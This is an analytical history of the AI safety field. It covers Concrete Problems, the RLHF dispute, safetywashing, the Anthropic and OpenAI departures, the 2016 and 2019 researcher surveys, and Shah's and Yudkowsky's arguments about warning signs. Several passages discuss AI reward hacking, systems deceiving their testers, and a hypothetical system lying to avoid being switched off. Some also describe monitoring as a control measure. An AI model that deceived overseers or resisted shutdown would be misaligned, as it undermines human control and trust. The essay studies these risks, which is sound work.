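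Scalable oversight is an example of a long-term worry that became an experiment. The worry is that people will one day rely on systems whose work they cannot fully check. In the robot's case, the designer wants a user who spent hours inspecting the office to be happy with it. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training run, so the designer uses a quicker signal, such as visible dirt, which the robot can reduce by hiding the mess under a rug.

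Amodei and colleagues turned this into a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a higher score, or reward. In their version, the program sees its reward in only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest method is to learn only from the scored attempts, which is slow. The aim is to use the unscored attempts too, and learn almost as fast as if the program had seen every reward. As a first test, they suggested Atari games in which the program receives a few scores directly and otherwise has to read the score off the screen. In a harder variant, the program could alter the displayed score without changing the real one.

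A year later Amodei's group at OpenAI had a working system along these lines. People watched pairs of short video clips of a program attempting a task and chose the better clip. As Amodei explained in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), an interview summary on a personal blog, the group trained a second model to predict these choices. The system could then request human judgements only where the prediction was most uncertain.

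The experiment tested scarce oversight, but not oversight by people who understand the task less well than the machine does, which is the harder half of the original worry. It still counts against Yudkowsky's 2013 forecast that in 30 years nobody would be working on how machines could learn complicated human goals, since people were doing so within four years. His defenders could point out that Amodei was present when Yudkowsky made the forecast and was already worried, so Amodei's work was no evidence that the rest of the field had changed.

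### Reasons to work inside the field

People who joined machine learning expected to gain credibility, and the reception of the 2016 paper gave them some reason to think they had. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described four White House meetings on AI that summer. Many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then brought up control and transparency when describing their own research. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

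Amodei said in the same interview that the response to *Concrete Problems* had been more positive than he expected. Etzioni had told a journalist that "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that they welcomed problems that a person could sit down and write a paper about. This agrees with Russell's 2014 diagnosis that the subject lacked a technical framework. But Amodei was describing praise for his own work two months after it appeared, and Etzioni could praise the paper without becoming more worried about superintelligence, which it had deliberately set aside.

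Another argument was that working on real systems teaches people how those systems fail. Amodei had seen speech recognisers that were almost as good as a person on clear American speech but terrible with other accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because of gaps in its training data. He had read Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and found them thought-provoking, but theorists writing about systems that do not exist rarely find out that they were wrong, and he wanted to be able to propose a problem, test whether a system had it, and try again.

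The weakness in this argument is its assumption that what researchers learn from present systems will still apply to much more powerful ones. In support of it, Amodei said that Bostrom's scenarios looked to him like side effects and reward hacking in a system more capable than people. Beyond that, he hoped that present work would "start to shed light" on the long-term problems. If the main danger is something that appears only in very capable systems, such as deliberately deceiving their testers, years of experiments on weaker systems might miss it.

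By 2017 he was more specific about which research would be useful both for long-term safety and for other reasons. An intelligent system predicts, acts on its predictions, and pursues goals. Researchers had concentrated on the first two because the goals in games and image recognition are easy to write down. He feared that developers would reach AGI with little experience of specifying complicated goals. He wanted more research on goals right away, and thought it should be worth doing even for someone who did not care about long-term safety.

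Amodei's interviewer asked why this required altruism, since companies also want products that do what people want. Amodei answered that research on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will do too little of it. He added that the field had many more promising directions than researchers, so what got done depended heavily on what interested them. Both points seem right, and the second is close to Karnofsky's claim that good researchers choose their problems somewhat randomly.

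If so, a few people could change what many others worked on by making a subject interesting. Amodei told Baum that since he joined OpenAI, several people had come to him wanting to work on safety, both newcomers and established researchers. He expected good results to attract more people until the subject was crowded and some moved on. He did not mind if much of the field left social effects to others, as long as enough people worked on them. Baum was less confident. When he had raised questions about social effects as an engineer, he was told, in effect, "that's nice, now get back to work". In his experience, researchers did not always go where the need was greatest.

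### Writing for a sceptical audience

Baum (2017) gave the strategy a theory in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, which distinguishes two ways of changing what AI researchers build. Extrinsic measures, such as laws, institutional rules and financial incentives, act on researchers whether or not they agree. Intrinsic measures are meant to make researchers want to build safer systems. They include encouraging new social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing the message attractively, and stigmatizing harmful designs.

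Baum thought that people had neglected the intrinsic kind, and that the other kind's success often depends on it. Most dog owners clean up after their dogs although hardly anyone enforces the law. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn it in protest. Similarly, a safety rule that researchers saw as an attack on their field might make them more hostile to safety.

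The people who joined relied mainly on intrinsic measures, meaning they tried to persuade researchers to care. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef 2015) presented the letter as the work of top AI researchers from industry and academia, an example of the institute using respected messengers. The cleaning robot was a way of framing the problem. Baum had to take most of his examples from other subjects, such as environmental protection, because almost nobody had studied the question for AI. His distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measures also shows a gap in the strategy. A researcher whom colleagues have persuaded to care may still work for an employer with other priorities, and persuasion alone gives the researcher no way to overrule the employer.

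*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updated the agenda five years after *Concrete Problems*, and Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. It named four problems: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks (robustness), detecting hazards (monitoring), getting systems to pursue human values that are hard to specify (alignment), and using machine learning against outside threats such as cyberattacks (external safety). The paper explicitly gave most weight to long-term and rare risks, but used examples such as stop signs, malware and financial crashes.

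Much of their case was about timing. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Early research also leaves time to discover errors. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians accepted a proof of the four-colour theorem for years before someone found the flaw. The argument about timing supports Yudkowsky's 2013 position that safety has to come first, and goes against Karnofsky's hope that late work might do better, but they aimed it at an audience that Yudkowsky had not expected to reach.

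Their other reason was competition. They pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed unsafely to keep up with a rival. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Companies and regulators might take similar shortcuts with machine learning. A strong community of safety researchers could reduce the temptation by making safe systems cheaper to build.

The paper was deliberately restrained about existential risk. In a later post that he co-wrote, Hendrycks explained that much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", and then went through many of the same research areas again with that risk in view. One can defend this as ordinary tact, since the four problems are worth solving for several reasons. But it also means that nobody can infer how many researchers shared its authors' main worry from how many read the paper or later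 worked on its problems.

That post belongs to *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series from 2022 that proposed a way for many academics to take part. Its three principles are that safety researchers should use the methods by which machine learning has solved other technical problems, avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety, and study the organisations and society around an AI system as well as the system itself. The series presented this approach as a complement to existing ones and argued that more speculative research could not absorb many people. By including the second principle, it conceded that the main objection to joining the field has some merit.

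### The dispute over human feedback

Critics object that people who join machine learning to make it safer end up making it more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Amodei and others demonstrated in 2017. OpenAI later used it to train language models, including the models behind ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. The critics argue that a technique that came out of a safety agenda made AI systems commercially attractive and so brought in money that sped up the whole field.

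In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stood by his work of 2017 to 2020 and said he was not persuaded by arguments that it had done net harm. He also warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and said that RLHF research was not automatically beneficial. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about a survey of the method's flaws, he regarded RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

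The size of the harm is hard to establish. One commenter in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it plausible that it had led to $10 billion of investment. A guess in the same discussion put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. On these rough figures, ChatGPT accounted for 2% to 5% of one year's investment, and RLHF for only part of that, since ChatGPT also needed a strong underlying model. But a one-year figure leaves out the competition ChatGPT set off among companies, which may have mattered more.

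The defenders' main reply is that someone else would have done it. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the method would probably have been developed anyway. The commenter believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after seeing how well GPT-3 worked, would have done the same or something equally good without the earlier research. This is a reasonable guess, but Schulman is an awkward example for the defence because he co-authored both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*, and so was one of the people whose presence in the field the strategy's supporters counted as a success.

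The reply also weakens the case for the research. If other people would have developed RLHF a year later, then Christiano and his colleagues brought commercial growth forward by only a year, but they also gave safety researchers only one extra year with the method. The early start was probably worth a good deal if researchers spent that year on debate and other harder problems, and if that work would have taken just as long whenever it began, but not if nearly all the effort went into better products.

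A milder criticism, which does not depend on anyone's estimate of the harm, is that safety researchers could have left RLHF to companies. Companies needed something like it to sell their systems, so they had every reason to develop it themselves. The researchers could then have concentrated on problems RLHF would not fix, such as a system learning to win people's approval instead of doing what they want. Amodei's 2017 answer was that companies underinvest in research whose benefits come late. That is a good reason for outsiders to work on those problems, but a much weaker reason to work on RLHF, which improved products within a few years.

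### Dilution and safetywashing

The next objection is that mainstream researchers will adopt the word "safety" but leave out concern for the long term. *Concrete Problems* made this easy, because a reader could work on distributional shift for an entire career without considering a system more capable than people. Amodei replied that the extreme scenarios are severe cases of the ordinary problems, so solving the ordinary problems also helps with the extreme scenarios.

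Ren and colleagues tested one version of the objection in *Safetywashing* (2024), with Hendrycks as a co-author, so this criticism came from inside the movement. They asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models on safety, measure anything separate from general ability. For dozens of chat models, they compared scores on these benchmarks with capability scores and with the computing power used in training. They found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities. A company could therefore raise its safety score simply by training a more capable model and report the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

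Steinhardt's 2015 argument suggests why this would happen with some tests. If a model's knowledge improves with capability but its values do not, a test that asks which action is morally right will mostly measure knowledge. A very capable model could get every answer right and still act differently when it has a task to complete. According to *Concrete Problems*, reward hacking can also arise because a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Researchers who compete on safety benchmarks face the same problem.

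Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety benchmark good, since the benchmark may still measure nothing useful. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, users are safer, so the improvement is real even when the correlation is high. But a high correlation does mean that the improvement would have come anyway, which makes it a poor reason to fund safety research separately. The finding also covers only models that existed in 2024. A safety property that has risen with capability so far could stop rising, or start to fall, in much more capable systems.

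Another response to the charge of dilution is to reject the narrow definition of AI safety behind it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the term should cover all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and that people should judge those efforts on their merits without drawing arbitrary distinctions between them. This is a fair point against anyone who dismisses research on bias or reliability. But it does not answer those who complain of dilution, because they think the merits differ enormously. Someone who believes that losing control of AI could kill everyone will still want to know how much of the research addresses that risk, and a broad definition makes this harder to find out.

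### Taking on the field's values

The last objection is that the people who join may change. Someone may enter machine learning to prevent a catastrophe, spend ten years among colleagues who reward papers and products, and come to share their goals. The incentives that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2015 would encourage this, as would a salary and shares in a company whose value depends on releasing more capable systems.

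Steinhardt described a related pressure in his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*. In his experience, people who strongly hold the engineering view of safety tend to consider the philosophical view confused and ungrounded, while people who strongly hold the philosophical view tend to consider most engineering work misguided and at best irrelevant to long-term safety. Newcomers who learn to do good engineering research therefore also learn from their colleagues to dismiss the arguments that brought them into the field.

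Yet in 2016 Amodei openly disagreed with the safety community about method, while saying that its extreme scenarios might eventually become relevant. He presented this view as something he had learned from research. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone has absorbed a field's prejudices or learned from its evidence, since both lead people to agree with their colleagues. One partial test is whether people resign, refuse work or accept a delay when agreement requires a sacrifice.

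### Anthropic and OpenAI

The strategy has had its largest effects at two companies. In 2021 Amodei, Olah and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which set out to build leading AI systems with safety as a central concern. This brought them more resources than the participants in the 2013 meeting had discussed. People who had worried about AI since before deep learning was profitable now controlled a large research budget, chose whom to hire, and could study the most capable systems directly. They had also added a competitor to a race that most of them considered dangerous.

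At OpenAI, safety researchers had less control. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the 2015 letter while at Google, and Jan Leike led the company's team on aligning systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Several other safety researchers left that year. These departures are evidence against the claim that joining gives people influence, at least when safety conflicts with a company's commercial plans. They are also evidence against the objection about values, because people who had fully adopted their employer's priorities would have had no reason to leave.

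Anthropic is the better test because its founders did not have to persuade sceptical managers. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic, which is run by two people who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, thus gave competition as a reason for weakening its rule. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2021 that competition might push companies to take shortcuts on safety.

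The company's reasoning may have been sound. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones could take the lead, and a pledge with that result is a bad one. Dropping it also did not mean that no company would ever pause, as events later in 2026 showed. But the argument for weakening the pledge is the same as the argument for founding the company, that it is better to have careful people at the front than to leave it to others. That argument can justify almost any concession as long as a worse competitor exists. It would have been more reassuring if Anthropic's leaders had said beforehand what evidence would convince them that taking part was doing more harm than good.

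Within about five years, the people who joined machine learning out of concern for the long term had made reward hacking and learning from human judgement ordinary research subjects. They have had much less success influencing decisions that required a company to give up something valuable for safety, which is where Baum's distinction suggests they would fail. Shared concern for the long term was not a substitute for outside rules, even at a company whose founders had that concern from the start.

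### The missing comparison

Whether the strategy was good depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Without Anthropic, its researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and had more influence there, or the same money might have gone to a company with no interest in safety. Without *Concrete Problems*, researchers might have taken up reward hacking a few years later, when their own systems began to do it. MIRI kept its distance from mainstream machine learning for longer, but it is no use as a control group because it was tiny and differed from the people who joined the field in its technical views as well as its strategy.

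Most of what is known about the effects of joining comes from people who did it, such as Amodei, Christiano and Hendrycks, and they would find it painful to conclude that they had made the danger worse. Their harshest critics often have a similar personal stake, because they based their own careers on the decision not to join.

Internal records could reduce some of the uncertainty. They might show whether groups with no interest in safety were close to developing RLHF in 2017, which would help settle how much time the early work gained or lost. They might also show whether safety staff ever delayed or changed a product that managers wanted to release. Such cases would be the best evidence for the strategy, but companies have commercial reasons to keep them private.

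Growth in safety research after 2016 cannot settle the question either, because AI systems were also changing. A student who took up alignment in 2023 might have done so after reading *Concrete Problems* or after using ChatGPT.

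## 2016 to 2021: the first surveys, and whether visible failures would persuade the field

People who argued in 2013 and 2014 about whether AI researchers would come to worry about long-term safety had little evidence beyond the views of colleagues they knew. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large survey of researchers who published at the main machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016 and was sent to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, of whom 352 (21%) replied.

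The survey took about 12 minutes, and the invitation did not mention its subject. Respondents were somewhat junior, averaging about 2,700 citations and nine years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and eleven years for a sample of non-respondents. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI, which is reassuring, although either might still predict views on risk.

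### What researchers thought in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the excerpt that respondents read from an argument by Stuart Russell, which the 2023 survey also used. Russell's concern was that AI systems could be very good at making decisions, not that they could be conscious or malicious. He warned of the danger of getting exactly what one asks for, and argued that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

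Russell added that if a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, since nothing in the goal counts against this. For example, if the goal of a factory's control system is only to raise output, pollution of the nearby river is one of the variables left out.

Seventy percent of respondents said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 39% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Only 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% said working on the problem at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% said it was more valuable. A third thought the problem was harder than others, which suggests that few rated the work less valuable because they considered the problem trivial.

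In its own analysis, AI Impacts described "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. This is fair for the premises, but for the conclusions it depends on how to count the 28% who rated work on the problem as exactly as valuable as other work. AI Impacts counted them as supporters, which is more reasonable than it looks, because hardly anyone was working on the problem in 2016 and treating it like any other would have meant a large increase in work on it.

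Asked more broadly about AI safety research in general, 47% of respondents wanted society to prioritise it more, 41% wanted no change and 11% wanted less. The median respondent gave HLMI a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance of an extremely good one. The case for worry often includes the claim that AI systems doing research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half of respondents thought the argument for this claim was unlikely to be correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be.

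In the survey, 74 respondents also wrote answers to a question about what people who worry about AI misunderstand. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is. Another 11 objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. A shorter forecast for AGI would not necessarily persuade those 11, because they rejected the scenario itself.

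Later in 2016, Oren Etzioni published a rival survey asking fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied (41%). Of these, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", 25% chose "never", and nobody chose the next ten years. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell responded in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was plainly worried, so the poll could not measure worry. It does support the view that most senior researchers thought superintelligence was distant.

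### The 2019 survey

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a partly overlapping team surveyed the field again in September and October 2019. They contacted 3,030 people, mostly authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, along with the respondents from 2016. Of these, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4, and the average was around the middle of the scale. Of the respondents, 3% said they were not familiar with it at all and 15% said they were very familiar (the survey's example was having worked on the topic).

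The most widely quoted result is that 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, up from 47% in 2016. The increase may not reflect rapid progress towards shared concern, because the questions were about different things. In 2016, safety research meant research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable, with long-term existential risk among the examples.

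The 2019 survey defined safety research as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Its examples were interpretability, robustness to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and alignment with the operator's true intentions. Unlike the 2016 definition, it did not mention existential risk or exclude work that mainly improved capabilities. Building a more reliable image classifier could reasonably count as safety research under the 2019 definition but not under the 2016 one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change in definition may explain the increase.

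The definition may have mattered less, since adding bias reduction to the list of examples did not noticeably affect respondents in 2023. But that list still mentioned existential risk, and removing the most controversial example is a larger change than adding an uncontroversial one. The comparison may also understate the change in support. Both questions were about priority relative to the present, and safety research grew between 2016 and 2019, so even a constant share wanting "more" would have meant support for a higher level. The 21-point rise probably reflects some real growth in support for research on reliability, but it's poor evidence that researchers had become more worried about catastrophe.

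*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found, however, that the same respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in 2019, compared with 5% in the 2016 survey. Their overall expectations of HLMI were slightly more positive than before, though the difference was not statistically significant. People tend to give round answers to such questions, so I would not read much into a fall from 5% to 2%, but it is hard to reconcile with a field growing more alarmed.

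Expectations about timing barely changed either. The combined 2019 forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method. Yet respondents had noticed that AI was improving, since the 2019 forecast was earlier than the 2016 one for 13 of 18 specific milestones. The expected date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers who expected particular milestones soon did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner than others did. This should discourage anyone who hoped that steady progress would gradually persuade the field that advanced AI was close, because researchers could apparently expect many milestones sooner without expecting HLMI sooner.

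### Shah's argument that researchers would fix what went wrong

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, had a reason for optimism that, unlike the watershed theory, did not depend on researchers agreeing that advanced AI was imminent. When AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019 (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019), he guessed very roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long term took no further action.

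His argument starts from the pace of progress. He expected AI to become twice as capable as a person, then three times, then four, rather than jump from below human level to thousands of times above it. Progress could still be fast, as long as people had time to correct each system before a much stronger one replaced it.

If progress is gradual, systems should fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, but researchers still have to notice the small failures. Shah thought this would become easier as systems became more capable, because they would probably learn concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers might then find a part of a neural network that responds to deception, much as they could already find parts of image classifiers that respond to particular shapes. He admitted that this was mostly intuition.

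The last step is for researchers to fix the cause of a failure, rather than just hide the symptom and release the system again. Shah's evidence was that after someone noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly, a great deal of research on fairness followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, but Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

This only requires researchers to be ordinary, conscientious engineers who dislike it when their systems misbehave. They don't have to fear extinction or adopt longtermism. If Shah was right, concern about extinction in surveys could stay flat for decades while the field did most of the necessary safety work.

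His optimistic 90% estimate also covered only the risk from systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. He thought people might still lose control by gradually handing the economy over to AI. A 10% chance of extinction is also twice the median that conference authors gave in 2016 for any extremely bad outcome. He put the chance of disaster at around 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he had little confidence in that number. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about how AI would develop, and much less about the character of researchers.

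### Whether failures would be noticed and fixed

Fairness is a mixed precedent. After Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the company blocked the label. *Wired* reported in 2018 that the software still would not identify gorillas. Shah's critics had this kind of patch in mind, one that stops the embarrassing output without fixing the classifier's underlying weakness.

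A better result followed *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for identifying a person's gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies named in the original study had greatly reduced those errors, but Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, still had high error rates. Companies can evidently fix a fault properly, but these three seem to have needed public criticism by name, and outsiders could easily measure this fault.

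AI Impacts also asked Shah whether companies might release a more powerful system despite safety failures because rivals would otherwise get ahead. He answered that extinction would harm the winner as much as everyone else, so even rivals like the United States and China would have strong reasons to be careful. He also doubted that anyone would win outright, since a slight lead would bring only slightly more power.

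Shah's reply on competition works only for developers who already believe that extinction is a real possibility. A company that sees a failure as an ordinary bug will treat it as one, and competition gives it a reason to see the failure that way. The reply therefore loses part of his argument's appeal, which was that researchers did not have to share the worry about extinction.

Another objection is that researchers may misread a failure. If a system hid information from its testers, they might conclude that it had met an unfamiliar situation. Shah thought it would be strange for researchers to notice that relevant information hadn't come up and fail to investigate, but he conceded that he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

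Deception is the hardest case for him because he thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly involve deceiving people. He replied that he would be very surprised if the first attempt at deception were the fatal one, because less capable systems would probably try it earlier, do it badly and get caught. This is plausible if progress is gradual. But if developers train a system until they no longer catch it deceiving them, they may have made it honest or only better at hiding its deception, and their test results would look the same either way.

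Shah said that historical case studies of how people handled new technologies, or studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind. Karnofsky had called for similar historical studies in 2013. Adam Gleave, another relatively optimistic safety researcher, thought the field was not paying enough attention to building safe and reliable systems.

Shah later joined Google DeepMind, where he worked on AGI safety. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he and his colleagues kept the first step of his 2019 argument, the assumption that capabilities would not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. But they also planned for systems that might be working against their developers, with monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defence in case training failed. Their plan did not rely on people noticing and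 fixing failures as they came up.

### The fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that researchers may wait for one another to react even if a failure is obvious. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

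Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by getting up to leave. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, since many alarms are false. He expected no equivalent for AGI. Researchers would keep seeing warning signs, but each would see that their colleagues were calm and do nothing.

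He also argued that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and flew two years later. A smaller example comes from the 2019 survey, whose respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people across a standard set of Atari games by 2024. About six months later, DeepMind announced that its AI had done so. But Zhang and colleagues found that researchers did not consistently underestimate the pace of progress. The 2016 respondents' forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were.

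The 2016 survey offers some evidence that researchers misjudge one another's views. Forecasts for HLMI varied enormously, yet AI Impacts noted that more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when it would arrive. If researchers misjudged their colleagues' fears as badly as their colleagues' forecasts, many could have been privately worried and assumed they were alone.

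Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She thought waiting for an alarm was the wrong way to think about public discussion of AGI. People in a smoky room may stay seated because they take their companions' calm as evidence that there is no danger, rather than because they fear embarrassment. Real groups can also start to act without a single unmistakable signal, for example because evidence accumulates, partial warnings appear or someone is willing to speak first.

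Her reply seems right about how groups usually change their minds. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew the contract. No accident had prompted the petition. It let each employee see how many others objected, which is much of what Yudkowsky wanted from an alarm. But the employees already agreed that helping to choose military targets would be wrong, and they were objecting to a single contract held by their own employer. It is less clear what AI researchers worried about long-term safety could have petitioned for in 2018.

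### The 2020 forecasting exercise

In July 2020, Ought, a nonprofit that built tools for reasoning and forecasting, organised a competition about when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah gave a forecast, and participants tried to change his mind and to predict where he would end up. He imagined interviewing leading AI researchers every year, namely the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, and answering three questions about each:

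- Is the person's work related to AGI?
- Does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
- Does the person agree that at least one of these concerns is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

The forecast was for the first year when, of the researchers with a "yes" on the first question, at least half also had a "yes" on both of the others.

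Shah initially gave about a 35% chance that this would happen within 20 years, 30% between then and 2100, and 35% later or never. He expected it to follow visible failures, probably in the last ten years before AGI. Although he expected researchers to fix problems as they arose, he thought there was about a 25% chance that agreement would never reach half of them. Most of that came from the possibility that too few researchers would respond to the failures, that consensus would take too long, or that the people he had chosen would not pay attention to safety. The rest came from the possibility that there would be no useful warning, either because progress was too sudden or because safety methods worked well until AGI and then failed.

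Several participants thought he was too pessimistic. One pointed out that counting only people whose work relates to AGI excludes most mainstream researchers, and that those who remain are more likely to have thought about the risks. That participant therefore considered 1% far too low a probability for the following year and a half. Another treated the 2016 survey results as a lower bound, since concern had grown, but was very unsure how many researchers would pass the test of understanding.

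The survey is weak evidence on the third question. Someone can call Russell's problem important and still reject any condition on building AGI, while a researcher who thinks superintelligence is 200 years away gives up nothing by accepting one.

One participant applied Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how long it has gone without happening. If the count starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, the rule gives about a 24% chance of agreement within 20 years. But hardly anyone was trying to persuade researchers then. Starting in 2013 instead gives about 71%, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting date.

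After reading a few weeks of comments in which informed people tried to change his mind, Shah changed his forecast only a little. He became slightly more optimistic and more uncertain, and he changed the forecast mostly at its two extremes. The winning prediction had kept the shape of his original forecast and lowered the chance of "after 2100 or never" by less than the other entries did.

### How far one failure should move a researcher

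The same failure can persuade one researcher and not another. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that the worry about losing control of AI is right. They then learn that a system lied to its testers to avoid being switched off.

Ana thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such an incident by now if the worry is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. That makes the incident three times as likely if the worry is right, so seeing it triples her odds that the worry is right from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

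Ben thinks that language systems imitate all kinds of human behaviour and that testers who look for lies will usually find some. He puts the chance of such an incident at 60% if the worry is right and 50% if it is wrong, a ratio of only 1.2. His odds that the worry is right become 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%.

Both have reasoned correctly. After three independent incidents of the same strength, Ana would be at 75% and Ben at 16%, and Ben would need about a dozen to reach 50%. In practice both would need more, because repeated incidents often share a cause, so the second is weaker evidence than the first.

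Shah's argument relies on failures to reveal the problem, so it would be weak if most researchers were like Ben. An experiment that ruled out imitation, for example by showing that the system lied only when it stood to gain something, might persuade Ben more than ten further anecdotes. Understanding what happens inside a system would also matter most here, because it could help researchers distinguish an intention to deceive from a confused answer.

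### When researchers agree on the facts

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every probability. They can fund a safety project that would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or a health project that would certainly save 200,000 lives. Ben counts only the 8 billion or so people alive now, so for him the safety project saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and he chooses the health project. Ana also counts a trillion future people, so for her the safety project saves about 10 million lives in expectation, and she chooses that. These numbers are invented too, but the difference in whom Ana and Ben count is enough to explain their disagreement, without further evidence about AI.

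Evidence could still end the disagreement. If the safety project lowered the risk by 3 in 100,000, it would save 240,000 people alive now in expectation, and Ben would choose it too. People's values affect how strong the facts have to be before they act.

Zhang and colleagues compared the machine learning researchers they surveyed in 2019 with a sample of US adults. The researchers rated making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values as highly important, but less so than the public did. They attached slightly more importance than the public to preventing critical failures of AI systems, such as a power cut across a whole region. Researchers may simply have found "aligned with human values" vague, but the pattern is also consistent with a preference for problems they can define.

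Researchers can react strongly when a use of AI offends values they already hold. In the same survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took it up. It is easier to say this in a survey than to resign, but the Google petition suggests that some of them meant it. These researchers already knew that weapons kill, whereas to worry about losing control of AI, a researcher has to accept an unfamiliar forecast and the possibility that ordinary, well-intentioned work contributes to the danger.

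In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested four reasons why technical researchers wrote so little about extinction. Humanity's survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue. Computer science had no tradition of discussing the possible harms of new technology in its papers. Most relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so authors explain it in terms of those. And the idea of dangerous AI first became popular through science fiction, which discouraged serious technical discussion.

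Only the last of these depends much on whether researchers believe the risk is real, and the others could persist even if everyone accepted that it was. The third is partly a result of the strategy behind *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which meant a student could read a good deal of safety research without learning that some of its authors were worried about extinction.

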